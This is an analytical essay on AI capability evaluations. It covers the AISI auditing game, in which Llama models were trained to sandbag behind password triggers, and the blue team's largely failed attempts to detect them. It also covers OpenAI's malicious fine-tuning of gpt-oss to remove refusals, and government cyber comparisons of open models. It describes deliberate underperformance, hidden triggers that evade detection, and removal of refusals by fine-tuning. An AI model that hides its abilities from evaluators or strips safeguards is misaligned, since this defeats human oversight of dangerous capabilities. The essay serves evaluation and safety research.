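The evaluator would also need to lock some models from the same family in several ways and show that noise exposes them. Without this control, a flat response could mean only that the test does not work on that family, as seems to have happened with the eleven locked models. This takes a lot of computing power when the tasks are long. Running 500 copies of one model through the 78 InterCode tasks takes 39,000 attempts, not counting the honest and locked models used for comparison.

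## The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game: training that also raises honest models

In most experiments so far, the researchers who tried to bring out a hidden ability knew which models had one. Someone evaluating a new model does not know whether it has one. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, published the results of a game in which the evaluators also lacked this knowledge. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones, and on which tests. The blue team did badly, but the game's fine-tuning experiments give unusually direct evidence of how much training raises the scores of models that were not trained to underperform.

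### Five models and a blinded team

Two of the five models were sandbagging. The red team made both from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, training them to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless a password was present. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks like those in InterCode, and its password was a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

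The other three models were honest, but two of them had habits meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the answer options before choosing one. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 300 extra layers that do nothing, which made it look like a model with 73 billion parameters.

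Besides InterCode, the red team chose BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), BigCodeBench (completing computer programs), GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test. An honest model could not score more than 5 points below the model it came from on any test that counted.

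In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged only Oak correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each honest model and at 25% for Cedar, which was sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed out of the five. The team was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew performs the same computation as the small Llama model the team had received as a trusted reference. The team had expected the models to be more capable than the reference, so it found a low score suspicious.

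The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time the team got two verdicts right, catching Cedar and clearing Maple. It still wrongly suspected Baobab and Yew, and it now wrongly cleared Oak. The team ran out of time before training any model on InterCode or tic-tac-toe, and it did not train Yew at all. The researchers did that training after the game, when they knew which models were which.

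### Training on one correct answer

The rules allowed the blue team up to 16 demonstrations per test, but it used only one. It expected a single demonstration to unlock a sandbagging model while teaching an honest one very little.

For each model and test, the team looked for a question that the model consistently got wrong and Claude Opus 4 consistently got right. It then fine-tuned the model on Claude's answer for 64 epochs, or 64 passes over that one answer. The team set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, so that the model would master the question about halfway through training. It ran the test on copies saved after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs and kept the one that scored highest.

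Choosing the best epoch this way exaggerates the gain. If five copies had equal ability and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

The table gives the gain from this training in percentage points, calculated from rounded scores. The last two rows show ordinary Llama models that the researchers trained for comparison.

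| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | BigCodeBench | InterCode | GPQA Diamond | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbags broadly) | 17 | 9 | 28 | 17 | 41 |
| Oak (sandbags on InterCode) | 7 | 6 | 36 | 5 | – |
| Baobab (honest) | 0 | 2 | – | 10 | 70 |
| Maple (honest) | 0 | 0 | – | 5 | 54 |
| Yew (honest) | 6 | 0 | 7 | 9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

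After the training, Cedar scored 1 to 9 points higher on each of the five tests than it had with the passwords. Some of its ability could still have been hidden, because gains from new learning could have masked a small remaining gap. A better comparison is with the original Llama-3.3-70B after the same training. Cedar finished within 4 points of it on every test, so little of Cedar's ability can have stayed hidden.

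Training also raised the honest models' scores, by about 4.6 points on average when tic-tac-toe is excluded. The largest gains were 10 points, for Baobab on GPQA Diamond and for the small reference model on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of the improvement probably comes from choosing the best epoch, and some may be ability that the original prompts had failed to bring out. Baobab is an unusual case because the red team's training data had included correct answers to GPQA Diamond questions. Before the blue team trained it, Baobab already scored 13 points above the model it came from.

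The tic-tac-toe gains are easier to explain because the opponent always responds in the same way, so a model can win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. Baobab's score rose from 28% to 98%, but it may not have learned anything about the game. A prompt can have the same effect. In the first phase, the blue team showed Maple a transcript of a win, and its score rose from 5% to 48%, which the team took as strong evidence of sandbagging. An evaluator who avoids fine-tuning so that the taught gain stays at zero also has to check that the examples in the prompt don't give away the answers.

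Apart from tic-tac-toe, every gain above 10 points came from a sandbagging model on a test where it was underperforming. A cut-off of 12 points would have separated the two groups, but the blue team could not have known that in advance. The team kept its wrong verdict on Baobab after seeing the model gain 10 points on GPQA Diamond. In an informal commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom suggest that this kind of training might have been enough if the team had more time and had not already been misled by other methods.

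### How much did training teach Oak?

Training raised Oak's InterCode score by about 36 points, but its password raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues note that the gain from training could have misled the blue team about how much Oak was sandbagging. The table gives InterCode scores in percent.

| Model | Normal prompt | With password | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 31 | 58 | 59 |
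| Oak | 28 | 41 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | – | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | – | 25 |

If the password reveals Oak's true capability, training raised Oak's score about 23 points beyond what it could already do. That is enough to reverse its ranking against Cedar, which beats Oak by 17 points when both have their passwords but trails by 5 after training. An evaluator who saw only the scores after training would report that Cedar was the less capable model. Cedar's hidden gap is about zero, so the condition for certifying a ranking would require Oak to lead by more than 23 points. InterCode has only 78 tasks, so if each model attempted each task once, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, and Oak's 5-point lead could easily be chance.

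Training only the supposedly weaker model would have avoided this mistake, but it would not have produced a ranking. To show that Cedar is weaker, an evaluator would compare a trained Cedar at 59% with an untrained Oak at 28%. To show that Oak is weaker, they would compare a trained Oak at 64% with an untrained Cedar at 31%. In both comparisons the supposedly weaker model scores higher, so neither supports the claim.

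However, much of Oak's 23-point gain from fine-tuning could be recovery of lost skill rather than new skill. The red team's training had apparently damaged Oak, because even with the password it scored about 15 points below its parent, the original Llama-3.3-70B, which scores 57% on InterCode. After the same fine-tuning, the parent scores 63% and Oak scores 64%.

Training could plausibly repair the way Oak fails. Oak often labels its tool calls "function" where the software expects "name", so the software cannot read them. The red team noted that more forgiving software might remove the sandbagging gap. If some of this habit persisted with the password, one demonstration containing correct calls could have fixed it on every task. Oak's true capability would then be about 57% and its taught gain about 7 points. Cedar and Oak would be roughly equal, as we might expect of two models with the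 same parent.

I think the repair explanation is more likely, since a single demonstration contains little that could teach a model to solve unrelated security puzzles. But we can't confirm this from the scores alone, and the gain from teaching could be anywhere from about 7 to 23 points. The distinction matters less for a model with published weights, because anyone could run the same training and get the 64%.

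Yew is a simpler example of how unreliable a ranking after fine-tuning can be. It computes the same function as Llama-3.1-8B, and before training the two scored 40% and 39% respectively on BigCodeBench. After training, Yew still scored 40% but the ordinary Llama scored 47%, so an evaluator who relied on this test would have ranked Yew 7 points lower even though the two models were equivalent before training. The researchers had used twice the learning rate for the ordinary Llama, and Yew's extra layers may also have changed the effect of the training. The two models scored within 2 points of each other on the other three tests that both took after training.

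### Demonstrations from other tasks

An evaluator may have no good demonstrations of the dangerous task and may have to train the model on a different one. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training a locked model on one subject usually unlocked others, but their models were also underperforming on the subject used for training. The auditing game included a model that was not underperforming on the task it was trained on.

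Cedar behaved like the earlier models. Training it on one GPQA Diamond answer raised its InterCode score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Only tic-tac-toe training did not raise its scores on other tests, which makes sense if the model had just learned a sequence of moves.

Training Oak on demonstrations of other tasks barely improved its InterCode score. Training on BIG-Bench Hard raised its score on that test by 7 points but did not change its InterCode score. A model that already tries its best on reasoning puzzles does not learn from training on them to stop underperforming elsewhere, so the lack of improvement was almost no evidence about whether Oak was sandbagging on InterCode. Even so, it led the blue team to wrongly clear Oak. In the first phase, the team had correctly judged that Oak was probably sandbagging on InterCode, giving it a 75% probability. It lowered that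 to 45% after training on two other tests did not improve Oak's InterCode score.

Suppose a developer without capture-the-flag demonstrations wants to show that Oak is no better at hacking than the small, trusted Llama model. Training Oak on other tasks would leave its score at about 28%. The small Llama scores 21% normally and 25% after training on InterCode itself, so the two models would look nearly equal. But Oak scores 41% with its password and 64% with the right demonstration.

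Transfer between tasks does not reliably identify sandbagging either. When the blue team trained the honest reference model on one BigCodeBench answer, its score on part of BIG-Bench Hard rose by 10 points, as much as it did after training on BIG-Bench Hard.

The team also tried anti-refusal training with about 4,000 examples, similar to the training that produces helpful-only versions. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model improved, and scores on most tests declined. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden capabilities this way, often with training examples much closer to the test questions. A helpful-only version can therefore still underperform for reasons other than reluctance to help.

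*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure. In this small study, fine-tuning without the condition that triggered underperformance recovered none of the hidden ability.

### Removing underperformance instead of detecting it

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. A detector has to flag sandbagging models without flagging honest ones, but both can respond to training in similar ways. To remove sandbagging, the developer doesn't need to know why a model's score rises, only to make sure that no model is left underperforming.

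This is good advice for judging one model against a fixed threshold, because a score raised by skills the model learned in fine-tuning errs on the side of caution. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model above 50% on InterCode, Oak's score of 64% would trigger them. If Oak's true capability were 41%, the developer would have spent money on safeguards it did not need.

When A and B are compared, the same error in B's score makes A look safer. The honest models' gains suggest how large this effect could be. One demonstration added 10 points to the scores of both Baobab and the reference model, which is more than an 8-point lead for B.

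According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, detecting sandbagging is also useful because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. A developer who removes the behaviour without noticing it would miss that warning.

Training on the test task is also not always possible. Outside testers often lack permission to train a model, and training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts could disrupt the way it works. The blue team could use demonstrations from Claude, a stronger model, but a developer testing the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to use.

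### Limits of the game

The game involved only five models (ten including an easier trial round) and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often the method would fail. Both sandbagging models in the main round came from the same Llama model, so the results can't show whether one demonstration would work equally well on another model family. Taylor and Bloom say better communication within the red team could have prevented this overlap.

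Like other locked models, Cedar and Oak may be easier to unlock than a real sandbagging model. They may also be harder to detect, because a real one might have to reason about when to underperform and could reveal that reasoning in its written output. Cedar and Oak probably have no concept of themselves as underperforming. The red team was preparing another model, Willow, that was more likely to have one, but did not finish it in time.

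The game's most important limit for ranking models is that the blue team wasn't allowed to compare untrusted models' scores with each other. Taylor and colleagues set this rule to simulate an evaluator with a single model to test, so the team could compare each model only with the small trusted Llama. The comparison of Cedar and Oak above uses scores published after the game, and nobody has tested whether a blinded team could put such models in the right order. A game to test this would need a reliable answer key, and judging by Oak, with-password scores may not be accurate enough.

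## OpenAI's gpt-oss: comparing a maliciously fine-tuned model with its rivals

In August 2025, before deciding to release gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI compared a fine-tuned version of it with several rival models. Gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its weights and train it further, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights or add safeguards once they are public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, making it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and they used the resulting scores to estimate the worst anyone could do with the model.

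OpenAI's researchers concluded that the fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly more capable than the open-weight models people could already download. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in its safety framework. In biology, a model has High capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

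### The fine-tuning

The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They fine-tuned the model mainly with reinforcement learning, using the software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0%.

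For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and to answer questions from public and in-house biology datasets. It added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because the model was furthest behind human experts at this task. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, gave it a command line and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

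### Scores on the biology tests

The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things specialists know but rarely write down. The long-form test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions about faults in published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench has 52 similar questions about protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not online.

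The table gives the scores, in percent, that Wallace and colleagues plot. The last row gives the human expert score they use as a benchmark for each test.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
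| gpt-oss, with biology training as well | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The released model scores zero on the long-form questions because it refuses to answer them. Most of the improvement on the biology tests came from removing refusals and adding browsing. The specialist biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points.

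Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but o3 leads by 1.2 points in the scores they plot. o3 also scores highest on that test in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Either difference is so small that it could be due to chance.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with browsing. SecureBio also set the models longer tasks and tested them by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found overall that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and produced less in-depth work.

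### How much effort the other models received

OpenAI put far less effort into drawing out the capabilities of the rival open-weight models. The researchers did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and did not give them the same tools. The table shows scores without browsing. When these models refused a question, the researchers used jailbreak prompts, or asked repeatedly and discarded the refusals.

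OpenAI also tested Perplexity Deep Research to see what browsing might add to DeepSeek. Perplexity had implied that this commercial search product was built on DeepSeek R1, and it is what SecureBio's tests refer to as DeepSeek "with browsing". OpenAI acknowledges that the unfamiliar harness made the result less certain.

o3 received more help than the open rivals but less than gpt-oss. In the biology tests, it had browsing and was a helpful-only version, but Wallace and colleagues do not describe any specialist biology training for it. In the cyber tests, it was the only comparison model. They used the released version there, since it refused only 0.7% of the time.

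### Is gpt-oss weaker than o3?

In the ranking condition, gpt-oss is model A and o3 is model B. Attackers can train gpt-oss, so o3's lead has to be larger than g_A, the ability that a better attempt could still bring out of gpt-oss or teach it. OpenAI was right to put most of its effort into gpt-oss, because this made it harder to reach the conclusion it wanted.

| Test | o3's lead over gpt-oss | gpt-oss's lead over the best open rival |
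|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 1.2 | 1.1 (Kimi K2) |
| Long-form questions | 0.5 | −5.3 (Qwen3 Thinking) |
| ProtocolQA | 11.0 | 4.4 (DeepSeek) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 6.5 | 7.3 (DeepSeek) |

On the first two tests, almost any further improvement in gpt-oss would erase o3's lead. ProtocolQA is the best evidence for the ranking. OpenAI aimed part of the training at this kind of task, but the whole procedure raised the released model's score by only 1.7 points, and another team would have to add 11 more to match o3.

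That is fairly good evidence, but the test has only 108 questions. If each model answered every question once and we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so an 11-point lead is less than two standard errors. Repeated attempts and the use of the same questions for both models would make the real uncertainty smaller.

Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed some of gpt-oss's capabilities because their training sets were small and covered the relevant skills unevenly, and because their harness was basic. They also did not try continuing pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of that text and roughly halved some of the biology data, so an attacker might gain by training gpt-oss on what was removed.

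The researchers have one piece of indirect evidence on this. OpenAI's o4-mini performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, but its biology data was not reduced in the same way. Once the researchers had removed refusals from both models, the two also performed about equally in biology. The missing data therefore does not seem to have weakened gpt-oss much, which suggests that restoring it would not bring a quick gain. Running the extra pre-training would have given stronger evidence.

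Another difficulty is that Wallace and colleagues use the helpful-only version's score as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless ones. Ranking o3 above gpt-oss requires a lower bound for o3. The helpful-only score is a lower bound on what o3 is able to do, because that version did answer the questions. But it may overstate what the public can do with o3, since users have to get past o3's safeguards, while users of gpt-oss can remove that model's safeguards by training it. If the released o3 scored only 30% on ProtocolQA when jailbroken, its lead would be less than 2 points.

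### The ranking in cybersecurity

The cyber-trained gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and its score was not clearly better than before the training. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. No model completed any of them unaided, so these tests can't rank the models.

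A 3-point lead only weakly supports a ranking. Wallace and colleagues warn that scores on the cyber tests can be uncertain by several points. They also tried other ways to raise the score, including supervised fine-tuning on successful transcripts from a predecessor of o3, and having the model propose several next steps and choose the best. None added more than 4 points, and they report that none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. But 4 points is more than the lead in the main comparison, and the true g_A could include gains from combining methods.

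The way gpt-oss failed also gives reason to suspect that it has some ability the tests did not bring out. It often misjudged time limits, made errors in using its tools, or gave up too early on an approach that was working. The researchers describe these as general weaknesses that cyber training was unlikely to fix. A harness that managed time and tracked progress might fix some of them, and the researchers cite earlier work in which more elaborate harnesses improved performance. OpenAI writes that its capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". A lower bound is enough for o3, but ranking gpt-oss below it requires an upper bound on what gpt-oss can do.

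The number of attempts matters too. The cyber score counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fit the curve

success rate after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reasons. When α is below 1, each extra attempt helps less than an independent one would. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private could afford that, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

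The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts rises. Suppose one model has p = 0.08 and α = 0.5, and another has p = 0.03 and α = 0.8. After 12 attempts, the first scores 25% and the second 20%. After 367 attempts, the first scores 80% and the second 97%. A small lead at 12 attempts is therefore weak evidence of which model is more useful to a patient attacker.

### Does gpt-oss advance on existing open models?

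The claim about open models is that gpt-oss adds little to what was already available. It does not require gpt-oss to be weaker than its rivals, only that any advantage is small. If m is the largest advantage that OpenAI would accept as small, the claim holds when

(gpt-oss's score − best rival's score) + g_A < m

where g_A is again the gap for gpt-oss. The rivals' own gaps drop out, because eliciting them better could only shrink gpt-oss's advantage. Attackers can fine-tune the rivals too, so their untrained scores understate what people could already do with them. Wallace and colleagues make the same point. They expect most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so a rival that still scores higher probably is more capable.

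The long-form questions support the claim well, since Qwen3 and DeepSeek both outscored the fine-tuned gpt-oss without extra training. The tacit-knowledge scores also support it if g_A is small. The TroubleshootingBench scores do not, because gpt-oss leads DeepSeek by 7.3 points, more than o3's lead over gpt-oss. Unequal access to browsing probably explains little of this, because browsing raised gpt-oss's own score by less than a point. Even the released model, without extra training, beat every open rival by more than 4 points, a difference that Wallace and colleagues call statistically significant. Fine-tuning the rivals in the same way might have closed the gap, but OpenAI did not test this.

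Whether 7.3 points is a "substantial" advance depends on m, which OpenAI does not specify. Averaged over the four biology tests, gpt-oss scores 4.0 points more than DeepSeek, the best single open rival, and 4.8 points less than o3. OpenAI treats the lead over DeepSeek as marginal, but the gap with o3 as showing that gpt-oss is below o3. The unequal effort partly justifies treating the two differently, since it exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek and understates o3's lead over gpt-oss. But neither difference is large compared with the errors found in the earlier elicitation experiments.

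The claim also relies on different rivals for different tests. Kimi K2 nearly matches gpt-oss on tacit knowledge but scores 12.8 points lower on ProtocolQA. Comparing gpt-oss with the best rival on each test is reasonable because an attacker could switch between models. However, someone who wanted to use only one model would gain more from gpt-oss than those comparisons suggest.

The same data could not support the opposite ranking. Wallace and colleagues write that their fine-tuned model is generally the most capable of the open models. Showing this would require an upper bound on each rival's capabilities, but OpenAI had only prompted the rivals. The researchers acknowledge that they underestimate the rivals' worst-case capabilities.

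### The outside reviewers

OpenAI asked METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI later explained that these outside reviewers did not repeat the fine-tuning because it took so many resources. According to METR (2025), they initially received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini.

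METR's review was deliberately narrow and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but reports that its conclusions did not change.

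The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Of the 17 that came from METR, OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. Some of the changes strengthened the upper bound on gpt-oss. For example, METR asked for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the exercises in finding protocol errors.

OpenAI declined a request to generate several answers on every test and keep the best. It had tried this kind of method on some tests and expected it to help little on the rest. A reviewer considered ProtocolQA an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting, but OpenAI declined to drop it because no other test gave the same information. Dropping it would also have removed o3's largest lead from the comparison.

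Another recommendation concerned attackers who use a closed model wherever it will answer and an open one for whatever it refuses. An open model that ranks below o3 could still add to the danger this way. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so measuring the combination on them would reveal little. That is a fair objection to using those tests, but it doesn't settle whether combining models would help in real attacks.

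METR's main remaining concern was OpenAI's High threshold. It noted that o3 was close to that threshold in biology and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. A ranking below o3 is reassuring only if o3 is safely below High. If o3 has abilities that the tests missed, the ranking still holds, but o3 may be closer to High than it appears. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

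METR also points out that the assumed attacker excludes some realistic cases. A biology start-up with more money could heavily retrain gpt-oss for its own purposes and publish the new weights for others to build on. Anything the model learned from that training would count toward g_A under the wider definition of capability, but it was outside the scope of the review.

### After the release

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken every model in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are no longer the strongest open-weight models available.

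The ranking of gpt-oss below o3 can become less secure over time even though neither model changes. Attackers can train gpt-oss on answers from stronger models than OpenAI had in 2025 and run it in better harnesses. Anyone with enough computing power can test OpenAI's worst case, because the weights are public. If someone gets gpt-oss to score above 28.2% on ProtocolQA, OpenAI's fine-tuning was not the worst case. A score above 39.2% would put it above o3 on that test, unless better elicitation also raised o3's score.

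The case that gpt-oss adds little has become easier to make, since stronger open models give attackers less reason to use it. In the abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. But this argument has to be made again for every release, against a rising baseline. If five developers in turn each release a model 4 points better than the best open model so far, each can call its own advance marginal, but together they raise the best open score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk of each model.

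## Unequal effort in comparisons of models from different developers

OpenAI trained gpt-oss heavily but did not fine-tune the open models it compared it with. Government evaluators, by contrast, can download an open-weight model and change it as they like, but they usually reach a closed model through its developer's programming interface (API), on the developer's terms. In their published comparisons, the open model usually comes out weaker than the best closed ones, so it is model A in the ranking condition, the one that evaluators most need to elicit well.

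### AISI's estimate of the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

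AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen need only a technical background, while eight need an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, the same closed models came closest.

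A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in cyber. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than seven months, which is outside the headline range. AISI considers this test weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has only a few such simulated networks.

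AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the attempt a few times. The published account does not describe the harness. AISI made no specific effort to elicit better performance from the open models, and says that its set-up probably underestimates them slightly.

The estimate of a four-month lag depends on two claims about GLM-5.2, that it is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and that it is weaker than the closed models released after Opus 4.6. The second claim needs an upper bound on GLM-5.2's capability, which AISI did not try to establish. If better elicitation would raise GLM-5.2's score, defenders have less time than the estimate suggests. AISI has no measurement to support the word "slightly".

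### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine capability benchmarks, two of them on cybersecurity. CAISI ran most of the agent tests with the ReAct agent in Inspect, a free software package from AISI. The ReAct agent is a simple harness that lets a model reason, call a tool, read the result and continue. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per task on most agent tests, and 300 messages on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

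CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. To check for configuration errors, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on two question sets. It also ran the maths tests with a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI used the American models through APIs, with the developers' system-level safeguards, such as filters outside the model, switched off. It did not remove any model's trained refusals or test versions from which others had removed them. GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, so removing refusals would probably have added little to its ExploitBench score. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but reports no fine-tuning.

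CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in much the same way in the spring. The table compares the estimates for both models.

| Model | Evaluator and tests | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, its own choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
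| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek selected the ones it reported. Later estimates also vary. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap for open-weight models in general and Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

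To combine its benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the values that best fit the results and rescales them so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, give or take 28, and Opus 4.6 has 999, give or take 27, so Opus 4.6 has about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. The margins of error cover chance variation but not elicitation. If a better harness raised DeepSeek's success rate from 50% to 60% on typical tasks, its score would rise by about 70 points, well outside the stated margin.

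The latest government comparison is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and planned to publish its weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted, and they again switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

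Elicitation of Kimi K3 would have to be very poor to account for a 44-point gap on ExploitBench. A much smaller difference in elicitation could account for Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2, whose own score differs by almost 3 points between the two reports.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could make 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Kimi K3 is clearly less reliable than the closed models, but an attacker who can keep trying might get the same result with it.

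### One model in two harnesses

A harness can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules the model has to work out, which tests reasoning rather than a dangerous skill. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in July.

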